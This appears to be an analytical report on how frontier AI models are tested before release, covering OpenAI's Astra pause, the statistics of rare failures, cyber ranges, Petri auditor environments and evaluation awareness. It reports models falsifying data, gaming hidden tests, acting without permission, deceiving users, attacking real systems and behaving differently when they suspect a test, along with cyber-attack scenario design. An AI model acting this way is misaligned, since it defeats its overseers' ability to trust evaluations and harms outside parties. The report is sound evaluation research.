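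The finding about pause commitments is easier to check than the grades, which are the judgements of a panel that shares the institute's worries. Reviewers worked mainly from public documents, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, so a company may get a poor grade because it publishes less, whatever it does in private. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because those companies' customers decide which safety controls to add. The index contains little information about testing windows.

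### The Astra pause

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is the best evidence that a developer will accept a delay despite competitive pressure. In July, during a test, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this and a partial pause on internal work the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

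On 18 August OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had made a wider stop, halting reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During that time it secured its research systems, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning.

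OpenAI used some of the delay for further tests. Since Astra might have memorised the flaws in an existing hacking benchmark, the company built a new one from 20 serious browser-engine flaws that had become public more recently. Its experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. In other tests, they gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks with a tempting but off-limits target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach that target in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

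But a four-week delay does not mean four more weeks of testing. Much of the effort went into security, and early in August OpenAI's technical staff said at a conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Even with the delay, Apollo had only three days to test this release.

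OpenAI reported that its pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Its main rival, Anthropic, did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In the race models, slowing down alone is usually a mistake. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called OpenAI's effort legitimate and argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, competition for staff can push companies towards caution even when they are under pressure to move fast to win customers.

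A second case followed within a month, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and was more deceptive than its predecessor. The new model was also less "lazy", which suggests that OpenAI gave up a commercially useful improvement because of the test results.

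This is stronger evidence than the August pause that testing can still stop a release, because no outside victim had forced the company to act on this model. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* but wanted outsiders to be able to find out how companies reach such decisions. Both cases come from one company in one unusual summer, so they are better evidence of what a developer can do under pressure than of what developers normally do.

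### More tests per day, and tests at other times

A day of testing in 2026 can include far more tests than a day in 2023 did. Apollo ran its simulated research task on Astra 30,000 times in three days, including control runs. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with the model. OpenAI also said it gave GPT-5.6 its "most extensive evaluation period yet", which combined human attempts to break the safeguards with large-scale automated testing. "Extensive" may refer to the amount of testing rather than its length, but a developer that runs twice as many tests in half the time has not simply cut back.

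Automation speeds up running tests more than interpreting the results. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor searched 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27. METR's staff read those 27 and decided that only 14 were real cases. More runs produce more flags for people to check.

Some testing now happens outside the weeks just before a release. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the request of the US government, and continued testing before the wider launch. A count of testing days that stops at the first release would leave out this later testing. Since August, OpenAI has also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists risk assessments it carried out in February to March and August to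 October 2026, alongside its reports on individual models.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues that outside testing should begin during a model's development, because a capable and misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, before any release. On this view, a short final testing period matters less if evaluators have already followed the model for months. Apollo's own test of Astra was short and did not follow this approach.

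### How much is due to competition

The evidence that competition is a cause is testimony. People who worked on OpenAI's tests in 2025 attributed the hurry to its rivals. They were in a position to know about the deadlines, but not always the reasons for them. Measuring the effect would require evidence that a developer shortened a planned test after a rival announced a launch. The table does not include the original plans, so it cannot show whether this happened.

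More frequent releases would shorten testing windows even if nobody rushed the testing of a particular model. METR published reports on four OpenAI releases between 27 February and 19 November 2025, with gaps of 48, 113 and 104 days. A six-month test of one model would have continued past the launch of the next. Models that differ less from their predecessors may also need less testing. METR, for example, judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. Competition is probably one reason for the faster schedule, but quicker development would allow more frequent releases even without competition.

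Cost and security explain some of the limits on outside testers. A developer may ration their requests because computing power is scarce, and it has good reason to restrict access to a model that can break into well-protected systems. Both restrictions make a test of the same length less thorough. More money in the market might not help, because testers need the same computing power that paying customers use.

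Measurement has also become harder, so the same amount of testing time can now be too little. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes if it counted cheating as failure and about 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted cheating as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, seven months later, the estimates were 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. More days with the model would probably have helped only if METR had also had tasks that were harder to cheat on.

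## How the length of a test limits what it can find

The information a developer loses by cutting a test short depends on the test's purpose. Testers need many runs to catch something a model does rarely, and long runs to learn how hard a task it can complete. Some of the work takes days, no matter how many computers are available.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare behaviour

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent of each other. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

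1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n must equal 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p. So n is about 3/p.

For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, this means about 30,000 runs. Smaller tests will probably miss it or leave a large chance of doing so:

| Runs | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
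|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would appear about 100 times a day in a product that handles a million tasks a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions daily.

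Common behaviours are much easier to find than rare ones. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of Apollo's research task, and at that rate seven runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Astra's rate was 17 in 10,000, so a test of 100 runs would miss the behaviour 84% of the time.

If n runs produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n, so 300 clean runs rule out only rates above 1%. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies this "rule of three" to conversations with AI agents, provided that testers choose n in advance and future conversations resemble those in the test. If the mix of tasks changes, testers must start the count again.

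Measuring how often a rare behaviour occurs takes more runs than seeing it once. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a model that failed 8 times in 100,000 runs. Even with that many runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3.5 to 16 failures per 100,000.

### Why 30,000 runs may not be enough

Real test runs are rarely independent, because testers often run the same task many times. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines developers' published results of zero or near zero. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30, depending on the challenge. A reader can't put any of these numbers directly into the formula.

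Repeating tasks can make a test much less likely to find rare misbehaviour than using a different task for each run. Suppose that one task in 100 tempts a model to misbehave, that it does so in 1% of runs of such a task, and that it never misbehaves on other tasks. The overall rate is 1 in 10,000 runs. With 30,000 different tasks, each run once, testers have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. With 100 tasks, each run 300 times, the chance is about 62%, because the test may not include a tempting task. With ten tasks, each run 3,000 times, it is below 10%.

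Jones and colleagues therefore give each query its own probability of producing the behaviour. The chance of at least one failure across n queries is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Testers can measure those probabilities to try to forecast failures at a larger scale than they have tested.

Reviewers also have to notice the behaviour when it occurs. If they catch it half the time, they need 60,000 runs instead of 30,000. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

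Automatic scoring is especially likely to miss misconduct that improves the score. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A program that checked only the final answers could have marked both attempts as successes.

### Elicitation takes attempts, computing and engineering

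The detection formula also gives the chance that a model succeeds at a task within a given number of attempts. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 96% chance in thirty. An attacker can often try again, so a test that allows only one attempt may understate the danger.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers in a run. Scores rose between the first submission and the best result by 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they were not. Hackers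 often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether an attack has worked.

A test's computing budget also limits what it can find. Testers usually set this budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older models did, so a fixed budget may hide more of each new model's ability.

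Larger token budgets also increase the estimated length of task that a model can complete. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could complete cyber tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate was about 14 hours. Both estimates are for an 80% success rate.

AISI has also built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence skills). A model must carry out a 32-step attack on a company's network to complete it, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

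Extra tokens can't fully make up for a poor scaffold. *AgentXploit* (2026) compares its own agent, built to attack software with known flaws, with Codex, a general coding agent. Codex succeeded in 38.4% of tasks with its default token limit and in 46.3% with the same limit as AgentXploit, which succeeded in 59.3%. The researchers may have tuned their own agent more carefully than Codex. But a determined attacker would tune a scaffold too, and a tester with three days will probably reuse an old one.

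### What only calendar time provides

Testers can do many short runs at once, as Apollo did with its 30,000 runs in three days. But many short runs can't always replace one long run, because each new attempt has to begin again. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget between separate attempts helped least on tasks where the model works in a lasting environment, such as a computer whose files it changes as it goes.

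Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that the best run by Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones used 100 million tokens, took around 10 hours and cost about $80. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost $2.4 million. If the developer allowed 100 runs at a time, they would take 125 days. In three days the tester could complete about 700 runs, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in about 1 in 230 runs.

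AISI mentions an even longer test, in which a model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software from scratch. At the speed of the Opus run, a billion tokens would take about 100 hours, so a single run of that length would not fit into three days.

Testers are turning to longer tasks because models now pass the short ones. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a set of scenarios that require a model to chain several kinds of attack. No model had solved these scenarios at the time. Long tasks are still scarce elsewhere. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's software tests take a human 16 hours or more.

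People also need time to study what a model has done. METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on which runs its staff counted as cheating and how they treated them. Some questions need more than transcripts. METR thinks that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether a model has learned to evade its developer's monitoring, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. In 2026 it got some access of this kind. Wiblin, in *Landmark new METR report*, describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a malicious Claude could run secretly on the company's computers. A later METR investigation of how quickly Anthropic was improving its AI took 11 weeks, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

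When testers find a fault, the developer needs time to fix it and the testers need time to test again. Retesting can take as long as the first test, because the old runs came from a different version of the model and don't count. If the fault occurred once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 new runs without it to be 95% confident that the rate is now lower.

Testing only an early checkpoint can mislead for the same reason. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, one version of the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version did so in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, two equally capable versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model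 had completed that range before, and the earlier version had tried and failed.

### The case for early release and iteration

Long tests may not be necessary if a developer can release a model early, see what goes wrong and fix it. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends "early release and iteration", but for risk-management practices rather than models.

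Karnofsky's main example is the if-then commitment, a promise to add protections once a model reaches a capability threshold. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses this term for promises like those in companies' risk policies.

Little is known about the risks of AI, and Karnofsky thinks that AI risk management could take decades to become as mature as risk management in other industries. Stopping AI development for that long seems unrealistic, and waiting for the science before managing any risks would leave people unprotected. He therefore argues that companies should adopt rough policies now, try them and fix their faults. Trying them may also be the fastest way to collect the evidence needed for better policies. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through the marriage, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and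 OpenAI.

This is a good argument for running an imperfect test today instead of waiting years for a better one, but it doesn't imply that a developer should release a model after a quick test. The detection formula does offer some support for early release, since a product that handles a million tasks a day completes 30,000 real tasks in about 43 minutes. A limited release would probably reveal many faults sooner than a laboratory could.

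But users then find the faults by suffering from them. That may be acceptable when a model refuses too many harmless requests, because the developer can see the problem and correct it. It is much harder to defend when the model might help someone make a biological weapon, because a later fix would not help the victims. Karnofsky concedes that it may be impossible to get solid evidence about such risks until dangerous systems exist, and by then the risks may be significant.

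Harm can also occur before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives three ways: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or the model itself may pursue goals its makers did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research. A developer can withdraw a model from the public or stop using it internally, but someone may still steal the model's files as long as the developer keeps them.

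METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to spend more effort on security and monitoring. It still thinks testing before release is likely to be necessary. Its argument weakens the case for adding all the extra testing time just before launch, when the company may already have been using the model internally for weeks.

### Which tests can be shorter

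Testers can stop a capability test early if the model completes the dangerous task, because they then know it can. If the model fails after using 5 million tokens, that is weak evidence that it would also fail with 50 million.

Testers can also stop when more computing no longer raises the score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. A budget of 10 million added only 0.3 points. Scores on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro also rose by just 0.3 points when the limit went from 16 million tokens to 30 million, but its usual limit is already high. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, according to AISI, so programming tests still need a large budget.

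In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets helped models solve more of the attack tasks in Cybench but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a test of defensive cyber skills. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on BOTS v1 with roughly a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used.

Tests for common behaviour can also be short. So can tests for rare behaviour that appears in brief runs, if the developer supplies enough computing power to do many runs at once. Cutting such a test from two weeks to three days may lose little information.

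The same cut would do much more damage to long attack simulations, searches for rare behaviour in long runs, and the study of ambiguous transcripts. Retesting after a late change to the model is especially vulnerable, because it can't begin until the developer has made the change. If the launch date stays fixed, every earlier delay leaves less time for retesting.

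## How a realistic test environment is built

Testing a model for longer helps little if the test environment is poor. The model may fail because someone misconfigured a server, or pass because the answer was in an unprotected file.

An environment for testing agents usually has seven parts, and a fault in any of them can make the score misleading or the test unsafe:

| Part | What it is | Example of a fault |
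|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | The real danger that the test represents | No real attacker would work this way |
| Task | The goal and the information given to the model | The instructions wrongly rule out internet access |
| Simulated world | The files, computers, networks and people it meets | An invented company has a real company's name |
| Scaffold | The software that gives it instructions, tools and memory | Its memory fills up halfway through a long attack |
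| Scorer | The program, model or person that marks the run | A copied answer counts as a solution |
| Boundary | The limits on what it can reach | One route to the internet is still open |
| Log | The record of what it did | Reviewers can't tell how it succeeded |

### From a hidden string to a company network

Many hacking tests for AI models are capture-the-flag challenges. The model connects to a vulnerable server and has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag. Scoring is easy because a program only has to look for the string.

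*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why AISI moved from challenges to cyber ranges. A typical challenge consists of a few Linux machines that can all connect to each other, with few false trails and hardly any monitoring to avoid. A real intruder, by contrast, has to explore an unfamiliar network and back out of dead ends without being noticed. Human competitors find much of this work boring, but testers can probably learn the most from it about how models differ from people.

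AISI runs many virtual machines (complete simulated computers) on its own servers, so its engineers can include Windows, put firewalls between parts of the network and install unpatched software fairly safely. Making the parts fit together, so that a document on one machine reveals something useful about another, is harder. According to Ghanem, tools that generate test networks automatically tend to lose such links, and the people who could build good ones by hand are mostly busy defending real networks.

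In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attack agents on networks where an intruder had to break through three machines in a row. Between 24.5% and 47% of the runs that got past the first machine failed to complete the attack. In a test with only the first machine, those runs would have counted as successes.

### Irregular's malicious employee

Irregular bases its multi-stage scenarios on real incidents. According to *CyScenarioBench*, its staff work out what decisions the attackers faced and turn them into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. They then build a new network to match. The scenarios stay private so that models can't learn the solutions in training.

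One scenario tests whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company steal sensitive data from a production database, the live database a business runs on. Irregular chose this risk because its customers and its own analysts considered it important. An employee usually starts with more knowledge than an outsider, so success in this scenario would be weaker evidence that the model could break in from outside.

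The model has to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys (secret codes that give access to a computer), work out how the target is set up, extract the data and try to avoid detection. If it never finds the keys, testers can't tell how well it could extract the data.

The engineers also had to invent a company. Irregular normally checks that an invented name doesn't belong to an existing company or website, but the check missed a little-known real domain. The instructions gave the model the company's name and the internal addresses of the target on Irregular's own network. Internet access was on, which Irregular says was unintentional in some of its environments, and in a handful of runs models attacked the real domain.

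Other scenarios of this kind contain simulated employees, some more careful about security than others, and recorded meetings in which someone mentions a password. They also contain internal wikis and badly configured old systems, so the model has to sort useful information from the rest.

Irregular's account doesn't give the success condition for the malicious-employee scenario. In its other cyber challenges, Irregular hides a flag that nobody could guess, and a run succeeds if the flag appears in the model's commands, their output or the model's answer. Hiding a flag among the sensitive records would be a simple way to verify the theft, but checking whether the model had avoided detection would need a separate measure.

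Before any model attempts a scenario, Irregular's staff estimate how hard each step would be for a person. In the method set out in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, they score five skills for each step, usually from 0 to 10. These include finding software flaws, gathering information and hiding from defenders. They combine the five scores, c₁ to c₅, like this:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

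A step's score depends mostly on its hardest skill, because each extra point represents a large increase in difficulty. A step with 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for stealth scores 3.2, while a step with 3.0 for both scores 3.7. The same formula combines the steps into a scenario, and planning the whole operation can add as many as two points. Irregular's worked example, a ten-step imitation of a Russian espionage group, scores 5.4 overall, although its hardest step scores 3.4.

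These scores are still judgements, even though colleagues review them. They also depend on what information the instructions include. If the model receives the target's exact address, port and service, the score for how widely it must search is 0.

### An environment written by a language model

In tests of behaviour, a language model can generate the environment during the test. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor plays the users and tools that the target interacts with, and the judge scores the transcript.

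In one example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a paragraph telling the auditor to play a partner in a wealth management firm. The auditor asks the target for investment advice and gives it access to client files. According to one file, an update the next day will make the system favour risky investments, which earn the firm higher fees. The researcher is testing whether the target will try to protect its current goals when it thinks nobody can see what it does with the files.

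The auditor simulates the files, writing their contents when the target opens them and the computer's reply when the target changes them. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. The judge collects quotations from the transcript and then scores it on 36 scales, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.

This is much quicker than building a network. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon building one experiment from scratch, and about 15 minutes recreating it with Petri. Adding scenarios is also quick, because each one needs only a new paragraph. Petri came with 111 scenarios, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more within four months. If the auditor simulates every tool, the target's commands can't damage a real system.

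The main weakness of an environment simulated by an auditor model is inconsistency. Real software runs a command or rejects it, but an auditor has to keep track of what it has invented and predict what a program would do. Anthropic warns that the auditor may fail to simulate complex software or large calculations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused itself with the target about 10% of the time. The auditor's style can also reveal that the scenario is a test. Its messages used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real people's messages to chatbots did.

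Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that an auditor without enough guidance invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They fixed the target's instructions and tools in advance, copying them from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, an extension of Petri, runs the target inside the real coding agent's software in a sandbox, while the auditor still guides the conversation.

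Realism can also conflict with the purpose of a test. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each move. A copy of the target criticised the drafts and chose the one most like real use. With GPT-5.5 as the target, the score for keeping to the assigned scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73. About 9% of GPT-5.5's criticisms took the scenario's goal into account, compared with 49% of those by Claude Opus 4.8. The conversation may therefore become lifelike but no longer offer the temptation the researchers wanted to study.

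Model-simulated environments are best for finding out what a model chooses to do. They are poor evidence of hacking ability, because an auditor may accept an attack that would fail against a real computer.

### Checking that the task can be solved

A failed run is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the task could be completed. The most direct way to check this is with a reference solution, in which a person or program completes the whole task.

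Jiang and colleagues built this check into a system that makes ranges automatically. It rejected all but 1,840 of 23,789 combinations of known software flaws because the steps couldn't connect. An agent then attempted the full attack on each remaining range and completed it on 1,148. Flaws that can be exploited individually can still fail in combination, for instance because a network rule blocks a connection the attack needs.

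The agent had a working method for exploiting each flaw, so its success proves only that a route exists. A model without that help might not find the route in the time allowed. Human baselines, which show how people do on the same task, help testers judge whether it could. Public hacking competitions provide these baselines free, but competitors publish their solutions, so AISI also has people attempt its private challenges.

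Some tests have no reference solution. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real phones, databases and other systems without planted flaws, so nobody knows in advance whether they can be broken into. Failing a single challenge therefore means little, so Irregular compares models across the whole set, which includes easier challenges.

Irregular also looks for partial progress. In one phone challenge, it installs an app with a unique name. The phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are installed, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's protections.

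Real systems also change. A flaw that was secret in June may be public by September, which makes the same challenge easier. Irregular therefore compares models only if they were tested on the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

### What the model is told

The wording of a task's instructions can change the result as much as it did in AISI's test of Astra, so anyone reading a score needs to know exactly what the model was told.

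Instructions can also be wrong. When Irregular tested an OpenAI model, the model was told it had no internet access but the environment provided it, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. A model that relies on such instructions has reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. Testers can check for this error before the run by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. SC Media also argues for recording each run's configuration, so that an evaluator who finds an error later can tell customers which results it affects.

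Invented names need checking before every run, because someone may have registered a matching domain since the last one. Irregular now recommends checking them continuously.

When one model (the auditor) plays the user in a test of another (the target), its questions become part of the target's instructions. Anthropic wanted to know whether models would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, but the auditor sometimes asked, "Are there any authorities that should know?" In those cases, the experiment measured how the target responded to a hint. Souly and colleagues found that their auditor sometimes turned harmless tasks into worrying ones, so in some tests they removed an instruction to look for misalignment.

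A control scenario can show whether a model is reacting to harm or only to suspicious wording. Anthropic created one in which a company secretly dumped clean water into the ocean, and the documents stated that this was harmless. Models still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often than when there was real wrongdoing.

### Whether anyone is defending

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its test ranges have no active defenders or defensive software and don't penalise a model for setting off alerts. A model that completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, has therefore shown that it can attack a weakly defended network. This is much weaker evidence that it could attack a company whose security team would notice the intrusion and shut it down.

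Some steps in an attack are difficult mostly because the attacker has to stay hidden. One data-collection step in Irregular's espionage example scores only 0.8, mostly for this reason, and would be almost trivial without defenders.

Some of Irregular's scenarios include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker. Testers can check such tools by running a deliberately noisy attack and confirming that it raises an alarm. They can then count the alarms in each run and report them alongside the success rate.

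### Shortcuts and unreliable scorers

Reward hacking means getting a good score by a route that the task's designers did not intend. Whether a route counts as reward hacking depends on what the test is for. Irregular removes the option of logging in with a stolen password from challenges about finding software flaws, but in the malicious-employee scenario, finding and using secret keys is part of the task.

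Checking only for the final flag doesn't distinguish these routes, so designers add intermediate checks. McFadyen and colleagues report that The Last Ones groups its 32 steps into nine milestones. Jiang and colleagues put a hidden objective on each machine along the route. If a model reaches the last objective without the earlier ones, it may have found a shortcut or a legitimate route the designers overlooked, and someone has to read the transcript to find out which.

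*SecRespond* (2026), a test of how well agents investigate a break-in, uses a checklist in which each item has a pass-or-fail criterion and a stated source of evidence. Human experts check the results at key stages of construction.

Scoring by a language model also needs human review. In Souly and colleagues' tests for sabotage of safety research, a model flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but when people read a sample of them, every one in the sample was a false positive.

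Judges can be inconsistent and biased too. When the same judge scored the same Petri transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-5 rated the OpenAI models in the comparison as less misaligned than other judges did. Ahlqvist and colleagues chose their judge by comparing candidates with human labels on 65 transcripts. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched the human labels better than one that scored all the qualities together.

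### Keeping the test contained and on record

The test environment should contain the model even if the model ignores its instructions. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends narrow permissions, short-lived passwords and keys, and practice in shutting a test down.

Strict limits on internet access can make a hacking test less realistic because real attackers use the internet. AISI had given models internet access for this reason, but it paused its riskiest tests after some models acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access and begun to monitor tests as they run.

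Monitoring a hacking test is unusually difficult because the logs are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make, and Irregular found that most existing monitoring tools flag those too. The people who build the environment therefore need to specify for the monitor which targets belong to the exercise.

### What a demanding benchmark costs

Irregular took six months to build FrontierCyber, according to Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026). Testing on real devices requires racks of phones and routers, and a way to reset each device to the same state after every run.

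Chris Canal of EquiStamp estimated that each secret flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of building an environment. Axios reports that one leading AI company dismissed Canal's concern and suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. This would save money, but the model could affect systems whose owners never agreed to take part.

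The expense also recurs, because later models may have been trained on descriptions of flaws that have become public. When models find new flaws in FrontierCyber, Irregular reports them to the companies that make the affected products, which is responsible but gradually makes the benchmark less useful.

Running a test is cheap by comparison. The AI Security Institute spent an average of about $10 per attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 on the most expensive attempt. At that average, 5,000 attempts would cost as much as one $50,000 flaw.

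Ranges can be built more quickly from known flaws. Jiang and colleagues' system took an average of 16.2 minutes to set up and first test each candidate range, or about 500 hours of running time for all 1,840. The flaws date from 2010 to 2026 and are public, so a model may have learned how to exploit them during training. Such ranges can test whether a model can link several attacks together, but success on them is weak evidence that it can discover new flaws.

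Testers can do most of this work before a new model arrives. During the testing window, they still have to recheck invented names and internet access before each run and read the transcripts afterwards.

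## Measuring whether a test looks like real use

Even a solvable, safely contained and well-scored task can give a misleading result if the model recognises that it is being tested. This is partly why Apollo could draw no conclusion from its tests of GPT-6 Astra. The problem matters most for simulated tests of behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and everything a model sees in a standard Petri test is invented.

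### Which way the error goes

The usual worry is that a model that suspects a test may be more careful than it would be with a real user, and so look safer than it is (a false negative). *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites work by Goodfire and AISI that found this effect in newer open-weight models (whose files anyone can download). A test can also make a model look less safe than it is. The model may take a risk because it thinks nothing around it is real, or do something harmful because it thinks the test's designers want it to.

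Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share a of runs when it suspects a test and in a share b when it doesn't. It suspects a test in a share t of test runs and in a share r of comparable real tasks. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, then

measured rate − real rate = (t − r)(a − b).

With a = 1%, b = 5%, t = 40% and r = 5%, the test gives a rate of 3.4%, while the real rate is 4.8%. The error disappears if suspicion doesn't change what the model does (a = b) or if the model is just as suspicious in real use (t = r), so a high rate of suspicion doesn't by itself make a test worthless. Testers can usually estimate only t, and they may underestimate it.

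### Three measures

Prompted awareness is how well a model can tell tests from real use when asked. Souly and colleagues at AISI measured it in two ways. In one, the model read two transcripts in random order and chose which was more likely to come from a test, so guessing would be right half the time. In the other, they loaded a single transcript into the model's context, as if the model had just taken part in the interaction, and asked whether the interaction had been a test.

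Stated awareness, often called "verbalised" or "unprompted" awareness, is the share of test runs in which the model mentions, without being asked, that it might be in a test. Another model searches the reasoning and output for such remarks, and people check what it flags. These remarks may not reflect what the model believes. Souly and colleagues saw models raise the possibility of a test, carry on with the task and later reason confidently as if everything were real. The measure also depends on what testers can read. GPT-5 scored zero, but AISI had no access to its reasoning.

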